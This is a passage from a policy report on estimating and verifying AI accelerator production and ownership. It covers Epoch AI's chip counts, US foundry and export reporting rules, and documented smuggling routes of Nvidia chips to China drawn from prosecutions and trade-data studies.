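Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 was further off. In January 2026 it estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of the chips, and in February Amazon disclosed just over 1.4 million. The estimate was based largely on two large campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, where satellite images and company statements suggested there were about 1.03 million chips. To estimate the total, Epoch AI had to guess what share of the AI company Anthropic's Trainium2 chips those campuses held (70% to 85%) and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used (60% to 90%). Those ranges imply a total between 1.35 million and 2.46 million. Amazon's figure falls inside that range, so the count for the two campuses may have been accurate.

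An estimate based on packaging capacity was more accurate. In February 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley used TSMC's allocation of its packaging lines to forecast 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for that year. Epoch AI calls this forecast quite consistent with Amazon's later total. Analysts making such estimates have to learn from industry contacts what share of the capacity each customer got. Packaged chips may also take months to reach a data centre.

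Memory deliveries give another ceiling on output, but the ceiling depends on which products the memory went into. An H100 carries 80 gigabytes and an H200 carries 141. If memory makers delivered 100 million gigabytes to Nvidia, it could have built up to 1.25 million H100s or about 710,000 H200s. A teardown would show how much memory each model uses, but not how many of each model Nvidia made.

Researchers can use customs data to find trade that one side did not record, by comparing one country's declared exports with the other's declared imports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggled AI chips. However, customs categories group AI servers with ordinary ones, and countries differ in how they value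 goods and record their origin. The records also give values in dollars, so estimating the number of chips again requires an estimate of their price.

Some companies disclose electrical power instead of chips. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from about 1.25 million to 2.2 million. The interval is wide because the conversion depends on the type of chip. At Epoch AI's assumed power per installed chip, 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.3 million H100s, or 910,000 B200s, which equal nearly 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

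### How Epoch AI assigns chips to owners

Koopmanschap and Barten write that 15.7 million chips can be traced to their owners. Epoch AI assigned most of these to owners by dividing up an estimated total rather than by tracking the chips. Its *Methodology* on ownership (a separate document from the one on sales) starts from Nvidia's statements that its biggest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. It splits that half using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what the buyers say they spend. For example, it raised Meta's share for 2025 from about 11% to 13%, because at 11% Nvidia would have been receiving a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing budget. The estimate for CoreWeave is more reliable, since the company disclosed that it had 250,000 processors in service at the end of 2024.

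The number of leftover chips in the "other" category is calculated by subtraction, so it includes the errors in all the other estimates. If the five big companies owned 68% of the total instead of 71%, the category would grow by 600,000 H100-equivalents. Most of the chips in it probably belong to smaller cloud companies. It should also include most of the chips smuggled into China, since Epoch AI assumes that these passed through server makers and small Asian cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a wide margin of error.

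Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could find owners for much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The data are not good enough to support that limit. A 5% error in the worldwide total would also be a million chips, and neither number includes chips that never appeared in a company's reported sales. Epoch AI also does not subtract broken or retired chips.

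### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend chips it makes, and its shares aren't traded, so outsiders have little revenue data to divide by a chip price. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer with listed shares, reported making 127,673 chips in 2025 and selling 117,436. Even these figures need interpretation, because the growth rates in the same report imply that Cambricon sold about 38,900 chips in 2024 but made only 25,000. Epoch AI assumes that the extra 13,900 were cheap chips for small devices, though sales of chips made in earlier years could also explain the gap.

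Epoch AI mostly compares other people's estimates of Huawei's output. Those for 2025 include estimates from the US Commerce Department, Bloomberg, and the research firms SemiAnalysis and Bernstein.

| Estimate for 2025 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | no split | no split | 200,000 |
| Bloomberg | none given | about 300,000 | none given |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
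| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI's best estimate | about 200,000 | about 600,000 | about 800,000 |

The official American figure is a quarter of the highest one. Epoch AI suggests that it may cover only chips made entirely within China. Until recent export controls stopped it, Huawei got processor dies from TSMC and memory from abroad, and it could go on assembling accelerators from whatever it had stored. Two limits then apply, and the lower one decides the output:

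accelerators ≤ (stored dies + new good dies) ÷ dies per accelerator

accelerators ≤ (stored memory stacks + new stacks) ÷ stacks per accelerator

A hypothetical producer needs two dies and eight memory stacks for each accelerator. It makes 400,000 good dies in a year and has 1 million in storage. Counting only the new dies gives an estimate of 200,000 accelerators, and counting the stored dies as well gives 700,000. Both die counts can be accurate. But if the producer has only 4 million memory stacks, it has enough for 500,000 accelerators, and the remaining dies will stay in storage.

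Yield affects the estimate less than one might expect from the argument about Chinese factories. If the invented producer's yield is 45% rather than 30%, its new dies rise from 400,000 to 600,000. The estimate from new dies alone rises from 200,000 to 300,000, while the estimate that includes the store rises only from 700,000 to 800,000. Yield will matter more as the store runs down.

Epoch AI prefers the SemiAnalysis figure for the 910C because it is far more detailed, and uses it to estimate Huawei's 2025 output at 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 450,000 to 620,000. This interval looks too narrow. If the Commerce Department's total of 200,000 chips were right, and all of them were 910Cs, Huawei's output would be about 155,000 H100-equivalents. The interval accounts for uncertainty about the chip's speed and some uncertainty about the number of chips, but very little about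 whether SemiAnalysis is right.

Estimates for 2026 differ just as much. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators, 136% more than the year before, and that Huawei will take more than half of the domestic market. That growth rate implies about 900,000 in 2025, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* gives a headline figure of 1.65 million AI processors from Chinese makers for that year. DIGITIMES counts only high-end cloud chips, which may account for some of the difference.

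Huawei's AI chip revenue could reach $12 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. That would be 1.2 million chips at $10,000 each, or 750,000 at $16,000. But the figure is based on orders, mostly for the new Ascend 950PR, and Huawei can only fill them if it has enough memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Together these would put Nvidia's output at around 200 times Huawei's. In the last quarter of 2025, the ratio in the sales count was 22. Huawei could be selling more than its new memory supply allows by using stored imports, but outsiders can't see how much it has in storage.

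### When an outside estimate can contradict a declaration

Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from about two-thirds of the estimate to 1.5 times it. If outsiders estimate with that uncertainty that a producer made 1 million accelerators, any declaration between about 670,000 and 1.5 million is consistent with their estimate. A producer that really made 1 million could hide a third of them. In the earlier example of an inspected packaging plant, inspectors who checked memory use to within 1% would probably have noticed if about 3% of output was hidden.

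An outside estimate can still expose a very large understatement. If Huawei declared 200,000 Ascends for 2025, the estimates from Bernstein and SemiAnalysis would be good grounds for demanding an inspection. They would not prove that Huawei had lied, because it could answer that it had declared only accelerators with newly made dies. A treaty would have to specify whether a declaration covers dies, finished packages or deliveries, and how it treats stock.

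An estimate based on the producer's accounts can also fail to expose a false declaration. If a company leaves 10% of its chips out of its declaration and the income from them out of its accounts, revenue divided by price will also be 10% too low, and the two figures will agree. The comparison is still worth making because the company would have to deceive its auditors and investors as well as the inspectors, and a listed company normally has more reason to exaggerate its sales than to hide them. But a government that ordered the concealment could stop the auditors from exposing it, and could also take the chips for its own use without a sale.

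Epoch AI's count also depends on producers in less obvious ways. It raised its assumed Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly because of Huang's figures, so the close match between its Hopper count and his is weaker confirmation than it seems. For Trainium2, it has largely replaced its own estimate with Amazon's statement. Both were sensible ways to improve the estimates, but those estimates can no longer be used to check either company's statement independently.

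Records from memory makers, packaging plants and buyers are a better check on Nvidia's declared production than on a Chinese company's, because Nvidia's suppliers and customers are spread over several countries. In China, the designer, the foundry and most of the buyers answer to the same government, and the memory supplier will too as Chinese firms make more of their own memory.

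## Reports that foundries and chip designers already owe the US government

Since January 2025, the United States has required foundries to report on certain customers and how many advanced chips those customers buy. The requirement followed the discovery that TSMC had been making processor dies that ended up with Huawei.

### TSMC dies in Huawei accelerators

US export controls bar Huawei from buying advanced chips from TSMC, whose factories use American technology. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments. It also stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*. Sophgo denied any link to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*.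 But according to TechSpot, two people told Reuters that Huawei had passed its design to Sophgo, which passed it to TSMC.

TSMC reportedly made nearly 3 million of these dies, according to TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei*. The 910B uses one such die and its successor, the 910C, uses two. If every die had gone into a working 910C, Huawei could have built 1.5 million accelerators, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the ratio Epoch AI uses. The real number must be lower, because some packages fail and Huawei may have lacked the memory to use every die. Huawei was still using TSMC dies well after the supply stopped. In October 2025, TechInsights reported finding them in several 910C samples, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

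The United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, according to Verdict. That April, Reuters reported (via the South China Morning Post) that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more to settle the Commerce Department's investigation. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion fine would imply orders worth at least $500 million. Divided among the estimated 3 million dies, that is about $170 each, a plausible foundry price for a large die, which gives the estimate some support.

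In 2025 it was unclear how or when the US investigation of TSMC would be resolved (Cao, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*), and neither side appears to have announced a settlement since. In February 2026 the toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for unlawful shipments worth about $126 million to SMIC, China's largest foundry. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) calls this the second-highest penalty in BIS history. The disk-drive maker Seagate had already agreed to pay more, $300 million in 2023, so TSMC had apparently not reached a billion-dollar settlement by then.

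If the Reuters account is right, the false information was about who the customer was. A physical sample exposed it, but only after TSMC had shipped the dies. TSMC could still have logged every wafer and die correctly, in which case an inspector checking the factory's reported output would have found nothing missing.

### The presumption that a chip is controlled

Before 2025, foundries relied heavily on what customers said about a chip's performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told foundries to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. In the preamble to its Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025, BIS admitted that this left gaps. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors were powerful enough to need a licence. A customer could also order a die just under the threshold and have a packaging firm combine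 it with others. Foundries could not always investigate further, because some contracts prohibited them from analysing a customer's design file, and a chip's performance is hard to work out from that file anyway.

The 2025 rule reverses the burden of proof by requiring foundries and packaging firms to presume that certain chips they want to export are controlled data-centre accelerators. It covers logic chips made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, and any chip with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that most advanced processes use. Under the presumption, exporting these chips to any destination requires a licence, a requirement that took effect on 31 January 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The presumption mainly affects shipments from a foundry to a chip's designer or to a packaging firm, and does not apply to complete computers.

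The original rule gave companies three ways to overcome the presumption.

The first depends on who designed the chip. BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Alphabet and Amazon. A designer not on the list can count as "authorized" if its headquarters are in Taiwan or in a country on either of two US lists of partner countries. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent can be based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and the designer must agree to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. This status was meant to be temporary. After 13 April 2026, a designer would have had to apply for approved status and would have stayed authorised for only 180 days after applying. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) later moved that date to 31 December 2026.

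The second way is for the foundry to package the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The third way is the same attestation from an approved packaging firm. BIS initially listed 24 such firms, including Amkor, ASE and TSMC.

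Foundries and packaging firms estimate the number of transistors without opening the design file:

transistors in a package = sum over all dies of (transistor density of the process × die area)

Suppose a process fits 90 million transistors per square millimetre. A die of 300 square millimetres then counts as 27 billion transistors and passes. Two of these dies in one package count as 54 billion and fail, which is why someone has to vouch for the finished package as well as the die. A single die of 600 square millimetres, a typical size for a large accelerator, also counts as 54 billion. Sophgo is based in China, so it could not have become an approved or authorised designer, and an order like the one it placed would probably have needed a licence under this rule.

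Counting transistors is a much better test than asking the customer, because a foundry knows its own process and can measure a die. But the limit of 30 billion transistors is generous. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. The rules control data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which a chip with the H100's performance per transistor would reach with about 24 billion transistors. A designer could therefore make a chip that exceeds the performance limit but stays under the transistor limit. The chip would still need a licence, but the foundry would no longer have to presume that it does.

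### What the foundry reports

Foundries must report to BIS every quarter on the accelerators, actual or presumed, that they make for authorised designers. Each report gives the designer's name, address and contact person, and lists the products with the quantity sold that quarter and, if known, their model numbers. The first report covered February to April 2025 and was due on 31 May.

The foundry also attaches a vetting form. Its questions include whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether it appears on US screening lists, whether a freight company is named as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. If any answer raises concern, the foundry has to investigate before it goes ahead.

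These reports are the closest thing in US law to a routine declaration of accelerator production, but they leave out most accelerators. Foundries don't have to report sales to approved designers, which include Nvidia, AMD, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom. This exemption makes sense because BIS designed the reports to reveal unfamiliar customers, but it means that a count of the world's accelerators based on the reports would cover mostly small designers.

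A front company in a partner country could still try to pass as an authorised designer. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a paper co-written by a former TSMC lawyer and published by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the rule and the worldwide licensing framework issued in the same week together closed most of the earlier loopholes, but questions whether BIS has the capacity to enforce the two measures. Its examples mostly concern the country quotas in the licensing framework, which BIS has since rescinded, but the foundry reports also depend on what companies say about themselves. A foundry can look up a designer's registered owner more easily than it can find out who supplied the design.

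### The rule in doubt, and the revision of November 2026

The foundry rule depended on that framework's worldwide licence requirement. When the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, it became unclear whether foundries still needed licences to send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* describes a letter in which John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, asked BIS to settle the matter. According to the letter, foundries had generally complied anyway. BIS evidently still considered the rule in force in April 2026, when it extended the deadline for designers.

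The interim final rule of November 2026 restores the requirement on a new legal basis and leaves fewer ways to avoid it. Designers from three groups of countries can no longer use the transistor count to overcome the presumption unless they are approved or authorised, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). The groups are arms-embargoed countries and those on two US lists, one for national-security concerns and one for missile-technology concerns. The same restriction applies to designers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries.

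This means Chinese designers now need a licence even for a small phone processor. Previously, an approved independent packaging firm could attest that a designer's chip was below the limit, and the designer could receive it without any decision by the US government. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC is halting some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a licence. Most Chinese designers will be left with the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

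The change also affects companies with no connection to China. Designers headquartered in Israel cannot become authorised, so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved. TSMC has reportedly held several shipments to non-Chinese designers while it checks compliance. The presumption has covered 16- and 14-nanometre chips since January 2025, although Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* presents this coverage as new. Under the change, fewer companies can overcome the presumption with a transistor count.

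This gives BIS more control, because it now decides on individual orders that packaging firms used to clear, but its evidence for each decision is not necessarily better. The attestation was based on a physical property of the chip, while the new test is based on where the designer and its owners are located, which front companies are set up to hide. BIS could combine the two by asking licence applicants for the transistor count, which would let it approve ordinary phone chips quickly.

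### The conditions for selling to China

The January 2026 rule on sales to China relies even more on what the seller certifies. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which includes Nvidia's H200 but not its B200. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires applicants to certify or supply nine things. Several are about the buyer, including its physical security, its procedures for vetting customers, and the names of any remote users in China and seven other places. The applicant also confirms that the chips are not for military use.

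The independent laboratory that tests each shipment must be headquartered in the US and have no financial stake in any party to the sale beyond its fee. It confirms that the chip's processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed to other chips are no higher than the application states. It can test a sample that it selects itself. If 1% of the chips in a large batch were a more powerful model, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

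The lab's certificate therefore shows what kind of chip is leaving. The rule does not require the lab to certify the number of chips, although the lab would be well placed to count them.

Quantity matters because of a cap. Exports of a model to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what American customers have received of the same model for use in the United States. BIS measures both sides in total processing performance:

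TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped to US customers for use in the US

For a single model, this is the same as counting chips. The US total covers the period from the model's first commercial shipment to the date of the application. If a seller has shipped 1 million of a hypothetical chip to American customers, it may export up to 500,000 to China. Overstating its American shipments by 100,000 would let it export 50,000 more. The cap stops growing when American customers switch to a newer model.

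The seller supplies both numbers with evidence and certifies that the exports will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from them. BIS promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" by any method it considers appropriate, but does not describe the methods. BIS could use records that other organisations hold.

| What the seller certifies | Who else could confirm it |
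|---|---|
| Chips exported to China and Macau | US customs, from export filings; the testing lab, if BIS asked it to count |
| Chips shipped for use in the United States | Server makers and American buyers |
| No delay to American orders | Customers waiting for chips |
| No foundry capacity taken from American users | TSMC, from its order book |

The export figure is the easiest to check. The American figure is harder, because a sale within the United States needs no export filing and the cap counts only chips for use there. A cloud company based in Seattle, for example, may install its servers in Ohio or Malaysia. Nvidia often sells to a server maker rather than to the final user, so it may have to rely on other companies to report where a chip ended up. If several exporters sell the same model, none of them can calculate the total alone, though BIS could add up the figures in their applications.

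Outsiders can only roughly check compliance with the cap. By May 2026, the administration had reportedly approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies. If all of these had been H200s and Nvidia had exported them all, the cap would have required at least 1.8 million H200s in the United States. This is possible, since Nvidia had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s outside China by October 2025, but nearly half of those would have to be H200s in American data centres. The approvals also covered AMD chips, so nobody outside the companies and the government can tell how close exports came to the cap.

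BIS can demand the underlying records. In May 2025 the Commerce Department sought Nvidia's sales records for its investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting chips, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. But that request came after the department had opened the investigation in 2024. A routine check on the cap would be more useful if BIS saw the sales records before it granted the licence.

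### What the reports cost and what BIS gets

BIS estimated that both rules would add little paperwork. It expected the foundry rule to generate 375 more licence applications a year, plus 1,704 other submissions that would take 385 hours in total, or about 14 minutes each. For the January 2026 rule it expected 100 more applications and 28.3 more hours, or about 17 minutes for an application with nine certifications and supporting data. These estimates might cover the time to fill in the forms, but they can't cover investigating a customer's ownership or establishing where a million chips are installed.

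Delays probably hurt the industry more than paperwork does. TSMC and Samsung have told Chinese consumer-electronics customers that some deliveries will stop while they apply for licences, according to a Financial Times report cited in Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*. TSMC makes phone processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. An industry insider expected Washington to approve licences for such chips, but slowly enough to disrupt manufacturing. Small designers are likely to suffer most, because a start-up can run out of money while its first product is delayed.

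In return, BIS learns the names of unfamiliar customers and gets signed statements that it can act on if they prove false. This seems worth the burden for stopping another order like Sophgo's. However, most of the protection against such orders comes from the presumption and the transistor count, which were in place before November 2026. The latest restriction adds a great many phone chips to BIS's workload. Its benefit depends on how many accelerators Chinese designers were getting through packaging firms, and BIS has published no figure for that.

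BIS could learn much more about production with little extra reporting. It has reserved the right to impose reporting requirements on approved designers. If it required quarterly quantities for their chips too, the few foundries that make advanced chips would only have to add figures they already hold, and BIS would have a count covering nearly all accelerators made outside China. Many entries would be for bare dies, so BIS would also need packaging records to work out how many finished accelerators were made from them. The count would still omit dies that Huawei gets from Chinese foundries.

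## How finished chips reach unauthorised buyers

Even a complete count of production would not show who ended up with the chips. Once a server leaves the assembly line, governments and sellers rely on what buyers tell them, and its actual route can depart from the declared one at several points.

| Route | What the records show | What really happens | Records that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
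| A front company buys inside the United States | A sale to an American customer | The customer exports the chips to China | Payments from China; the company's registration |
| A reseller or broker in a third country forwards the goods | Delivery to a buyer in that country | The goods continue to China | Onward customs entries; the payer's identity; the power supply at the declared site |
| A cloud operator imports more than it installs | Delivery to a real data-centre company | Some chips never enter its data centres | A count of installed chips, compared with imports |
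| A Chinese institution buys restricted chips inside a larger contract | An order for a computer system | The system contains chips that needed a licence | The itemised contract; serial numbers |

Real cases often combine these routes. An American front company may well send its goods through Malaysia, for example.

### Front companies in the United States

A seller needs no export licence and makes no export filing when supplying an American company. A smuggler who controls such a company can therefore get chips without telling the government anything until the chips leave the country.

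Prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, allege a fairly small scheme of this kind. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned Janford Realtor, a company that never took part in a property transaction. The indictment alleges that they and two others used it to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Four hundred A100s, the generation before the H100, allegedly reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Their combined processing performance equals that of about 125 H100s. Investigators stopped two more exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

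Bank records would have raised questions about Janford, since the group allegedly received over $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. Another clue was that Ho tried to rename the company "Janford AI Solutions Realty" in May 2025, according to FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. The 400 A100s had gone by then, but a supplier who looked into the company could still have refused later orders.

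The Tampa charges date from November 2025. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) covers five prosecutions, including this one. It mentions guilty pleas, judgments and a decision to exclude key evidence, but does not link any of them to the Tampa defendants. The account of the scheme therefore remains an allegation.

In Operation Gatekeeper, the Houston case announced in December 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to court documents cited in the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court set his sentencing for 18 February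 2026.

Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China. Covering Katy, a local news site, reports that Hsu and his company bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth from a supplier in North Carolina and paid $53 million. At $28,000 a chip, $50 million is about 1,800 chips and $160.8 million is about 5,700.

The same investigation led to charges against Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who runs the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. The complaint against Gong alleges that intermediaries bought chips by claiming that the customers were in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence. Workers at American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and the export papers allegedly described the goods as generic computer parts. Neither man had been convicted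 when the Justice Department announced the case.

If the complaint is right, the seller's invoice and the export filing gave completely different descriptions of the same box. But American sellers don't routinely send BIS their domestic invoices, and a customs officer normally sees only the filing. To notice the mismatch, an officer would have had to open the box or know what the exporter had recently bought. On the customer's side, prosecutors say that Yuan helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company, and agreed to instruct them not to say that the goods were going to China.

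### Resellers and brokers in third countries

An exporter can also declare the chips' next destination correctly but lie about their final one. Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles, allegedly did this on a large scale. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced his arrest on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that Earthmade bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them through Malaysia and Singapore to China (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). Shipments to Malaysia and Singapore needed no US licence at the time, so false documents allegedly named acceptable users there.

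One transaction shows how an accurate shipping document can support a false declaration. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes an order of 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. The packing list gave Kuala Lumpur as the destination, and prosecutors do not dispute in the indictment that the servers were shipped there. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to China. If the email is genuine, a Malaysian official knew that the servers had moved on, but American investigators could have learned this at the time only if someone had told them.

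Payments could also have raised suspicion. Prosecutors say Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally charge to move other people's goods, so it is odd for them to pay for the servers. Lui faces two conspiracy charges, each carrying up to 20 years in prison, and a smuggling charge carrying up to ten. These are allegations, and the reports of his arrest mention no plea.

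In another Californian case, the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* announced charges against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, whose company, ALX Solutions, allegedly bought more than 200 H100s and said its customers were in Singapore and Japan. Pakistan Today's *Two Chinese nationals in California accused of illegally shipping Nvidia AI chips* cites a federal agent's statement that more than 20 shipments went to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but the money came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China.

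Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, describe a scheme that got past the manufacturers' own checks. Nvidia and the server maker Super Micro restrict sales of servers with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports that buyers must be on a list approved by Nvidia, document who will use the servers and agree not to resell them. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from both companies must also inspect the site.

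The Taiwanese company Flying Tiger Technology had got onto the list and ordered 130 servers. According to the indictment, the defendants knew that the data centre of Chief Telecom, a company that rents out server space, had too little electricity and bandwidth for the servers. A manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office allegedly asked Nvidia to approve the order anyway, claiming the required verification was complete.

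Power records could have exposed the difference. A server with eight B300s draws roughly 14 kilowatts, so 130 would need about 1.8 megawatts before cooling. Nvidia could have asked for the site's electricity contract and compared it with that figure. Confirmation from Chief Telecom might not have been enough, because one of its project managers is a defendant, and the electricity supplier would have been a more independent source.

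According to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that 74 of the 130 servers entered China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and then Hong Kong. The authorities seized the other 56 in Taiwan. If each server held eight chips, about 590 B300s reached China. The head of Flying Tiger, who is still at large, allegedly received more than $21.2 million from the resale, or about $286,000 per server.

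The indictment of 24 August 2026 charges eight people with breach of trust and forgery. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that a ninth defendant faces charges in a related case about money allegedly siphoned from a distributor. Prosecutors want the maximum sentence of five years for four of the nine. Super Micro said its cooperation with the authorities had led to the arrest of two former employees, and Nvidia said it would help resolve the allegations.

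Trade records can show onward shipments that have not led to criminal charges. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that studies illicit networks, used such records in a study published on 9 September 2026 (C4ADS, 2026). The study describes three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China: Southeast Asian trade networks, purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions, and companies whose ultimate owners are hard to identify. In the trade networks, C4ADS found 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is close to the price of one of Lui's servers.

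All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an investigative group, had already found six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, bound for two Chinese companies through Vietnam and Malaysia. In both studies, the customs entries were accurate enough for outsiders to identify the chips. This may be because an exporter in Vietnam can break American law without breaking Vietnamese law, so it has less reason to lie to Vietnamese customs. The false or outdated record would then be the original seller's, which lists Vietnam as the final destination.

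C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so its method misses anyone who describes the goods vaguely. It says its findings almost certainly understate the real volume.

### Cloud operators that import more than they install

A data-centre company has an obvious use for thousands of accelerators, so a large order looks normal. If it diverts some of them, the purchase and import records may all be accurate. Inspectors can look for a gap with another version of the material balance:

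chips missing = chips imported − chips installed − chips in storage − chips returned or resold with permission

Suppose an operator imports 50,000 chips, installs 35,000 and reports 15,000 in storage. All the chips are accounted for if the crates contain 15,000. An honest company waiting for a power connection could report the same figures, so inspectors would need to open crates as well as count installed servers. They would also need to test what they found to check that it was real. A US indictment over Super Micro servers alleges that conspirators used dummy servers to mislead inspectors, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

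The largest suspected case is Megaspeed, the Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS uses it as its example of unclear ownership. Bloomberg's reporting, as Epoch AI summarises it, suggests that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that US authorities opened a criminal investigation in 2025 and that the company maintains its business is lawful.

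### Restricted chips inside larger contracts

Some Chinese buyers record their purchases openly. C4ADS searched government procurement records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for a total of $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were usually a small part of a contract worth millions, and the sellers were often regional companies that Nvidia had not authorised. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* argues that this makes individual purchases harder for American regulators to notice.

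The contract can be accurate here. If the chip was smuggled, the false statement came earlier, when somebody bought it from Nvidia or a server maker, and the chip probably reached China by one of the other routes. But an itemised contract still shows that a restricted chip is in China or on offer there. If investigators also had the chip's serial number, they could trace it to the server maker's original customer and learn which buyer's declaration to question.

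The contracts are weaker evidence of recent smuggling than the total of 56 suggests. C4ADS gives four examples, and only one is an awarded contract that names a restricted accelerator. In that contract, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. A contract at Peking University's health science centre includes restricted networking equipment, and one at Minzu University is for a facial recognition server whose chips the fact sheet does not name. The last, from Shanghai Maritime University, is a tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards. C4ADS marks it as not yet awarded, so it shows only what the university wanted to buy.

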